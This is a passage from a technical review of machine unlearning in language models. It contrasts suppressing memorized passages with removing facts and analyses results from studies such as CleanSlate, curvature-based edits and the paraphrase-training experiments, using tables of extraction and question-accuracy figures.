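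One test looked for the shortest prompts that would make a model output each of the first five sentences of the Harry Potter series exactly, and did the same for rewritten versions the model had never seen. After Obliviate, the originals needed prompts about as long as the rewritten versions did, so by this measure the model treated the original wording much like unfamiliar text. The test covers only exact output, so it doesn't show whether the model could retell the scene.

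### Comparing the edited model with an unexposed twin

For ParaPO and Obliviate, a surviving paraphrase is a success, and for data removal it is a failure. In both cases someone has to measure it, and that takes three models: the original, the edited version, and a twin with the same training except for the passage. The original's paraphrase rate shows how often the model retold the passage before the edit. The twin's rate shows how often a model does so using only the prompt, other documents and luck. The share of the passage's effect that survives the edit is then

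surviving share = (edited − twin) / (original − twin)

The value would be 1 if the edit had changed only the wording, and 0 if the edited model retold the passage no more often than a model that had never seen it.

For steered Pythia, the estimate of how much survived depends heavily on the twin's missing score. When all outputs above the similarity threshold are counted, the original model scored 84.2% and the most strongly steered one 24.4%. If a twin would score 5%, about a quarter of the effect survived. If it would score 15%, about a seventh did, and if it would also score 24.4%, nothing survived that this measure can detect. Zhang and colleagues used unexposed models elsewhere, but only to check that the signal they use to find memorized tokens responds to exposure. Neither *ParaPO* nor *Obliviate* reports paraphrase rates for the three models.

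Researchers could make a first attempt without training new models, because the Hubble pairs and the injection method of Huang and colleagues both provide a model trained on a passage and an otherwise matching model that was not. They would edit the exposed model, then give the edited model and the two originals the same prompts and take the same number of outputs from each. Some prompts should give the passage's prefix and others should ask for a retelling of the events, because an edit that works on the prefix prompts may not work on the retelling prompts. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote which output would check each one against a list of details from the passage. The list should leave out anything already in the prompt and favour details that nobody could guess, such as the forty-one gulls, over those that would fit any story about a lighthouse.

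If an edit makes the model write nonsense, its paraphrase rate may fall below that of its twin, the model trained without the passage, and the surviving share of recall would be negative. Applying the same edit to the twin would show how much damage alone lowers the rate. There is usually no twin for text memorized in pretraining, so it is more practical to start with passages deliberately added to the training data.

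## How unlearning a sequence differs from unlearning a fact

A developer who stops a model from reciting a biography usually wants it to keep answering questions about the person's life. Someone who asks for a private detail to be forgotten wants no correct answer in any wording. Both requests go by the name of unlearning, but they differ in several ways:

| | Unlearning a sequence | Unlearning a fact |
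|---|---|---|
| What has to go | One particular order of tokens | An answer, however the model words it |
| What supports it in the corpus | Copies and near-copies of the same text | Documents that state or imply the fact, often in different words |
| Which prompts reveal it | The prefix, or something close to it | Questions in many forms, and prompts on related subjects |
| What a model retrained without it would still know | Often the facts in the passage, from other documents | Other facts about the subject, but not this one |

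The retraining in the last row is harder to do for a fact than for a passage. A researcher can remove a passage from the training data by deleting its copies, but removing a fact requires finding every document that states or implies it. For example, if the fact is that Agnes Tolley kept the Pellow Head light in March 1911, deleting the newsletter isn't enough if a staff register says she served there from 1909 to 1915, because a model could infer the answer from the register.

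### A telephone number, a famous quotation and a rare detail

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", the digits are both the suffix of a sequence and the answer to a question. If only one document contains the number, a model retrained without that document could only guess it. Data removal and output suppression then require the same result, and no paraphrase can preserve the number while changing the digits. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) contrast card numbers and passwords with visual concepts such as Tokyo Tower, which can appear in many different photographs. They suggest that for an exact string, testing a model on the same examples used for unlearning may be adequate. That is reasonable for the answer, but the prompt can vary. An edit that blocks the digits after "Alice's phone number is" could leave them available to someone who asks how to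 reach Alice.

A famous quotation, by contrast, appears in thousands of documents. Merullo and colleagues prompted their edited OLMo 2 7B models with "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*. After BalancedSubnet, the model continued correctly with the fire and the cauldron. After the curvature edit, it kept repeating "toil and trouble". Both edited models still completed the opening of the United States Constitution. These are single outputs, but they show that an edit can remove one famous text and leave another. They don't show whether the model still knew which play the line comes from, because a model could retain either the line or that fact without the other.

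The forty-one gulls are a rare biographical detail with only one source, so data removal has to eliminate both the sentence and the number, while output suppression might need to eliminate only the sentence. A test of exact wording is most misleading in this case, because a model that still gives the right number after unlearning could not have learned it from another document.

### Learning facts without reciting, and reciting without learning facts

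*MUSE*, a 2024 unlearning benchmark, scores verbatim recall and knowledge separately. It compares the model's continuation of a passage with the original and checks the model's answers to questions about the content. Both scores are necessary because, even before unlearning, a model can reproduce a passage but fail questions about it, or the reverse.

*FictionalQA* shows how this happens during training. The researchers had GPT-4o invent about 100 events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn the sheets into documents in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and the multiple-choice tests used only those that GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the relevant document. The researchers then trained Llama and Gemma models on batches of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

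Accuracy on the questions rose during the first 500 training steps. By then the models had made fewer than five passes through the invented documents, and the strongest models were still far from completing all of them word for word. Larger models gained more. A model trained only on the web text didn't improve, so the invented documents caused the gain.

By contrast, training on the fact sheets reduced the loss on them almost to zero, which means that the models had memorized most of the sheets, but it improved accuracy on the questions less than training on any other version of the data. The models learned more usable knowledge from varied documents than from bare lists of facts.

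Both results need qualifying. Accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events the team had left out of training as on the other questions, so some of the gain must come from something other than the specific facts, such as the style in which GPT-4o writes correct answers. There were also few fact sheets, so training repeated them much more often than the documents. And because GPT-4o wrote the questions from the documents, some may concern details that aren't on the sheets. The experiment is good evidence that low loss on a text doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it, but weaker evidence about how much factual knowledge a model gains before it can recite the text.

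Part of the difference between text and knowledge scores also comes from the length of what the model has to produce. Suppose that a model gives each token of a familiar passage a probability of 0.85, and an edit lowers this to 0.70:

| | Before: 0.85 per token | After: 0.70 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 25-token suffix | 1.7% | 0.013% |
| Two-token answer, one attempt | 72% | 49% |
| Two-token answer, at least one success in five attempts | 99.8% | 96.5% |

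With an extraction threshold of 0.1%, the passage stops being extractable while accuracy over five attempts hardly changes, even though the edit weakened the passage and the answer equally at each token. A drop in extraction with stable question accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an edit affects wording and knowledge differently.

### Songs and books spread through the corpus

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, test the two kinds of recall on real works. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts and 50 books, with 12,088 questions about their content. One question is where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep (in the cupboard under the stairs). The aim is output suppression, meaning that the model should stop reproducing a requested work but still answer such questions.

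Most unlearning experiments begin with a prepared forget set. But a songwriter who asks for a song to be suppressed supplies only the song, and the developer has to decide which text to train on. Jha and colleagues show how hard that is by searching training data for pieces of each work. They measure coverage, the share of the work's words that fall inside a run of at least N words found in the corpus.

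In a sample of the data used late in Olmo 3's pretraining, 94.2% of the words in "Never Gonna Give You Up" fell inside matching runs of at least five words, and 56.4% fell inside matching runs of at least 25. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, these included a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a restaurant review and a programming answer that uses the lyrics as filler text. A search for complete copies would miss most of these documents. New songs spread quickly too. Every word of Morgan Wallen's "Smile", released on 31 December 2024, fell inside a matching run of at least 50 words in a web snapshot from January 2025.

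Parts of a work's text can also be in the corpus before the work exists. About 20% of the words in The Weeknd's "Red Terror" are in runs of seven or more words that match data collected before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-32B were trained before his song "Drive" came out, yet both models give a high probability to parts of its repetitive chorus.

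A memorized song can have as many supporting documents as a well-known fact. The song's sources share its wording, so string matching can find many of them, while documents that state the same fact may have no phrase in common. Jha and colleagues found that extractable passages often have many matches in the corpus, but they treat this as a diagnostic rather than proof that the matches are the cause.

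### What happened to answers when the lyrics went

To test unlearning, Jha and colleagues used overlapping windows and the 0.001 threshold, like Cooper and colleagues, but with 100-character prefixes and suffixes. For each model, they requested the suppression of 50 works with at least 5% of their windows extractable, though only 38 works met that condition for OLMo-3-7B.

One way of choosing the forget set was BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. They used it to search about 11% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, taken from topics such as entertainment and literature, and cut the results into windows. Then they trained the model with SimNPO, a simplified version of negative preference optimization. With their settings, its loss for a forgotten suffix is

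forget loss = −log σ(2ℓ)

where ℓ is the model's average loss per token on the suffix and σ is the same function as in ParaPO. The forget loss is about 0.69 when the model predicts the suffix perfectly, 0.13 when ℓ is 1, and 0.002 when ℓ is 3. Unlike gradient ascent, SimNPO therefore almost stops changing the model once the suffix has become improbable. A second term preserves predictions on Wikipedia text.

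They also tried UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself after lowering the copy's raw score for each correct token by 10. If the copy gave the correct token a probability of 0.99, the target probability becomes about 0.004.

The table shows results for search-based forget sets and "evaluation-aware" ones. The evaluation-aware sets are built without the search and contain every window of the requested works, including the test windows.

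| Model | Forget set | Method | Extractable windows, requested works | Extractable windows, other works | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | BM25 | SimNPO | −43.1% | −30.8% | −0.2 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | BM25 | SimNPO | −1.0% | −2.9% | −0.1 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | BM25 | UNDIAL | −97.8% | −79.6% | −0.1 points |
| OLMo-3-32B | Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | −100.0% | −97.0% | −2.7 points |
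| OLMo-3-7B | Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | −100.0% | −72.2% | −1.0 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | −100.0% | −79.6% | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | −100.0% | −82.7% | −21.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | −100.0% | −83.1% | −5.2 points |

Unlearning appears to have separated text from knowledge in the first row, where OLMo-3-32B lost over two fifths of its extractable windows and almost none of its accuracy. In the second row, OLMo-3-7B still recited nearly everything after SimNPO, so its stable accuracy doesn't show whether facts survive the removal of text. UNDIAL provides a proper test on the same model and forget set because it removed nearly all the extractable windows, and accuracy still fell by only 0.1 points.

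However, the accuracy figure covers questions about all the works, not just the requested ones. If the questions were spread evenly across the works, about 1% would concern the 50 requested ones. OLMo-3-32B answered 35.1% of all questions correctly before unlearning. If it had scored the same on that 1% and then forgotten every answer, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.4 points. A fall of 0.2 points could therefore mean that the model lost about half of what it knew about the requested works. For OLMo-3-7B and its 38 works, a fall of 0.1 points could mean the loss of nearly as large a share.

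The other works don't fully solve this problem. They also lost a large share of their extractable windows, but OLMo-3-7B could reproduce only 2,108 of their roughly four million windows before the edit. Most of the questions therefore concern works that the model hardly recited, and the model could still answer them even if the edit removed facts along with memorized text. Separate accuracy figures for the requested works would show whether it removed facts.

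The choice of questions also favours widely known facts. Jha and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of two other models could answer it, to exclude answers available only to a model that had memorized the work. The filter may miss some of these, because the other models may have trained on the same works, but it makes the test less likely to include a fact like the forty-one gulls, which a model could know only from one obscure source. The test also counts an answer as correct if any of five attempts succeeds, which makes a moderate loss of knowledge hard to detect.

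### When the developer supplies the exact text

SimNPO suppressed only 1% of OLMo-3-7B's extractable windows with the forget set found by search, but all of them with the evaluation-aware set. SimNPO can therefore change that model when it trains on the right text, which points to the search as the cause of the earlier weak suppression. The evaluation-aware sets were also larger, with 8,084 windows instead of 2,432 for the 7B model and 67,323 instead of 2,737 for the 32B model. Because Jha and colleagues kept the number of passes fixed, the larger sets also meant more training steps, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to better text.

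In every model, complete suppression also affected works that nobody had asked to suppress. Even the most selective combination, SimNPO on OLMo-3-7B, removed 72.2% of the extractable windows from those works. Jha and colleagues attribute this to overlap between different works' sources in the corpus. The retain set is another likely cause, because it consists of Wikipedia text and does not protect other song lyrics. BalancedSubnet had the same side effect on Dolma passages, and its retain set also excluded memorized text.

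Removing text can also damage a model's knowledge of facts, most clearly in Qwen3-8B. SimNPO lowered this model's question accuracy from 34.7% to 12.8%. Most of the questions concern works other than the 50 requested for removal, so the damage must have extended far beyond those 50. The model's average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and language fell by only 3.9 points, so the loss was not simply a general collapse.

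UNDIAL removed the same windows from Qwen3-8B but lowered its question accuracy by 5.2 points. Because both methods had the same target, the difference comes from how they change the model. A developer who asks only for a text to be suppressed can't assume that the model will keep the facts in it.

### A curvature edit that removes facts too

CleanSlate's methods train on particular works, whereas the curvature edit removes weight components that matter little on average and doesn't need a list of passages. Merullo and colleagues measured how the edit affected other abilities in OLMo 2 7B. The edited model kept 74–86% of its original score on closed-book questions, which it has to answer from its parameters, and 93–99% on open-book questions, which come with a text containing the answer. Its logical reasoning scores were 95–106% of the original.

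Scores fell more on closed-book questions than on open-book ones, which suggests that the model had specifically lost access to stored facts. Both kinds of question require the model to understand a question and write an answer, so if the edit had mainly damaged those skills, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts.

The table compares the edit with BalancedSubnet on the same model. TriviaQA and PopQA contain factual questions, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems.

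| Test | Unedited | BalancedSubnet | Curvature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| PopQA, closed-book | 80.7% | 77.9% | 59.8% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 61.0% | 44.7% |

The two edited models had similar perplexity on ordinary text and reproduced few of the Dolma passages, but they differed greatly in factual recall. BalancedSubnet kept almost all of the closed-book accuracy, while the curvature edit lost about 13 points on TriviaQA and 21 on PopQA. BalancedSubnet damaged open-book answers slightly more than the curvature edit did.

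The two methods affect facts differently because they are designed to remove different things. BalancedSubnet targets listed passages and protects ordinary text, so it is unlikely to delete a weight that many everyday sentences need for a fact. The curvature edit protects only the directions that many texts use. A fact that appears in a handful of documents may depend on a rarely used direction, just as a memorized passage does, so the two can be almost indistinguishable under this method.

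Results for individual kinds of fact support this explanation. Accuracy changed by only a few points on frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on one of the rarest, the name of a company's chief executive. Merullo and colleagues took this ranking from an earlier study of a different OLMo model, which ordered relations by a measure related to frequency. They didn't count the facts in OLMo 2's own corpus. The trend is plausible, but it doesn't show how many documents must contain a fact for it to survive unlearning.

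Arithmetic performance fell further than factual recall, so it is harder to describe what the edit removes as "memorized facts". In one GSM8K problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized common sums, or precise calculation may depend on rarely used directions. The same uncertainty applies to facts, since low curvature shows that few texts use a direction but not what the direction does.

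The CleanSlate and OLMo 2 results are therefore compatible. A targeted edit can suppress a song whose facts appear in many other sources, while an untargeted edit can weaken rare facts that nobody chose to remove. No one has tested whether the curvature edit would also lower accuracy on CleanSlate's questions. If this explanation is right, accuracy should fall most on details with few sources.

### Facts learned in several wordings

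How a model learned a fact may also affect how easily someone can remove it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) trained models on facts about invented people, using either one sentence per fact or three paraphrases, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". They then used gradient ascent and task arithmetic to remove some of the facts.

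An edit is selective if it lowers the model's scores on the target facts faster than its scores on other facts. Wu and colleagues measured this at increasing edit strengths and calculated the area under the resulting curve, adjusting for each model's starting scores. A value of 0.5 means that scores on both kinds of fact fell at the same rate, and higher values mean more selective forgetting.

By their count, the models trained on paraphrases did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons that tested the facts in new wordings, and in 39 of 48 that used the original training sentences. They did so even though they knew the facts better to begin with. On new wordings, Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases, compared with 0.47 after training on single sentences. One possible explanation for the comparison results is that the paraphrases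 taught the model to use the same internal representation for different wordings, so an edit aimed at one wording also affected the others.

The advantage was often small. With gradient ascent on the original sentences, for example, the adjusted score rose from 0.55 to 0.62 for Llama 3 8B but fell from 0.59 to 0.55 for Llama 2 7B. The 48 comparisons also count each experiment twice, with and without the adjustment for starting scores. For new wordings, the paraphrase-trained models won every unadjusted comparison and lost only in adjusted ones. Some of the apparent advantage may therefore reflect better initial knowledge of the facts that were supposed to stay.

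In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues put several facts about a person into one short biography, which is closer to how real documents present them. When they tried to remove only some of the facts, the adjusted scores fell between 0.45 and 0.61, mostly close to 0.5, so the edits removed the other facts almost as fast as the targets. Removing everything about 12 people worked better, and so did training on biographies that gave each fact its own sentence. Making a model forget Tolley's illness but remember her career is the harder kind of task, because the same paragraphs are likely to mention both.

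### Facts from papers in an open corpus

The facts in those experiments were artificial. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, instead chose scientific papers from Dolma and tried to make OLMo-3-7B-Instruct forget the papers' claims. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, including multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions. If unlearning with one set makes the model forget the claims, it should also fail on the other set.

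The effect of unlearning mostly didn't carry over from the first set of questions to the second. For computer science papers, combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set lowered accuracy on the first set from 94.2% to 58.2%, but accuracy on the second fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%. As with passages that return after a small change to the prefix, the edit had affected the model's response to the form of the prompt more than the information behind it.

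There were exceptions. For papers that journals later retracted, unlearning with the second set lowered accuracy on the first from 87.9% to 54.9%. When Paul and colleagues applied negative preference optimization with a retain term to medical claims in Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell to 26.7% on the set used for unlearning and 15.4% on the other. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%, so much of that apparent forgetting may have been general damage.

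Starting accuracy is high partly because the team used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct itself to decide which questions were valid. Some answers may also be guessable or appear in other papers, and there is no comparison model trained without the chosen papers. The experiment therefore can't show how much the model learned from any particular paper, but it is good evidence that unlearning often fails to carry over between questions.

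### Why injected facts are a misleading comparison

Many benchmarks for factual unlearning use facts taught to the model after pretraining instead of facts learned during it, which may make unlearning easier. Chew and colleagues compared the two in models that process both images and text. They used real faces and landmarks that the models knew from pretraining, and invented ones that they taught the models later. With the same method and settings, knowledge of the invented subjects collapsed during the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

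One reason to expect this is that restoring the parameters from before a fact was injected removes it completely, with no loss of other pretrained knowledge. An unlearning method that reverses recent training may come close to doing the same. Knowledge from pretraining can't be removed this way. Chew and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the model, removing it must also remove some other knowledge. The experiments involve recognizing images, so the size of the difference may not carry over to text-only models. Still, these experiments and the failure of Rupa and Andy's probe to recognize injected strings are reasons not to treat injected and natural targets as interchangeable.

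Studies of sequences and facts often differ in exactly this respect:

| Target | Learned in pretraining | Added by further training |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Passages that Pythia recites, used by Sakarvadia and colleagues | Invented articles used by Russinovich and Salem |
| Fact | Claims from papers in Dolma, used by Paul and colleagues | Invented people used by Wu and colleagues |

Suppose a method removes invented biographies (lower right of the table) more easily than the passages Pythia recites (upper left). This wouldn't show that facts are easier to unlearn than sequences, because the two cases differ both in what the method has to remove and in how the model learned it. A fair test would use the same model and method in two cells of the same column, with targets that occurred about equally often.

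The Hubble models make such a test possible because they were pretrained on known numbers of copies of both passages and biographies. Researchers could make a model unlearn the wording of one group of biographies and the facts in another, then test it on both groups with the same kinds of prefixes and questions. Testing the twin models trained without these texts would show how many of the answers came from guessing or from other documents.
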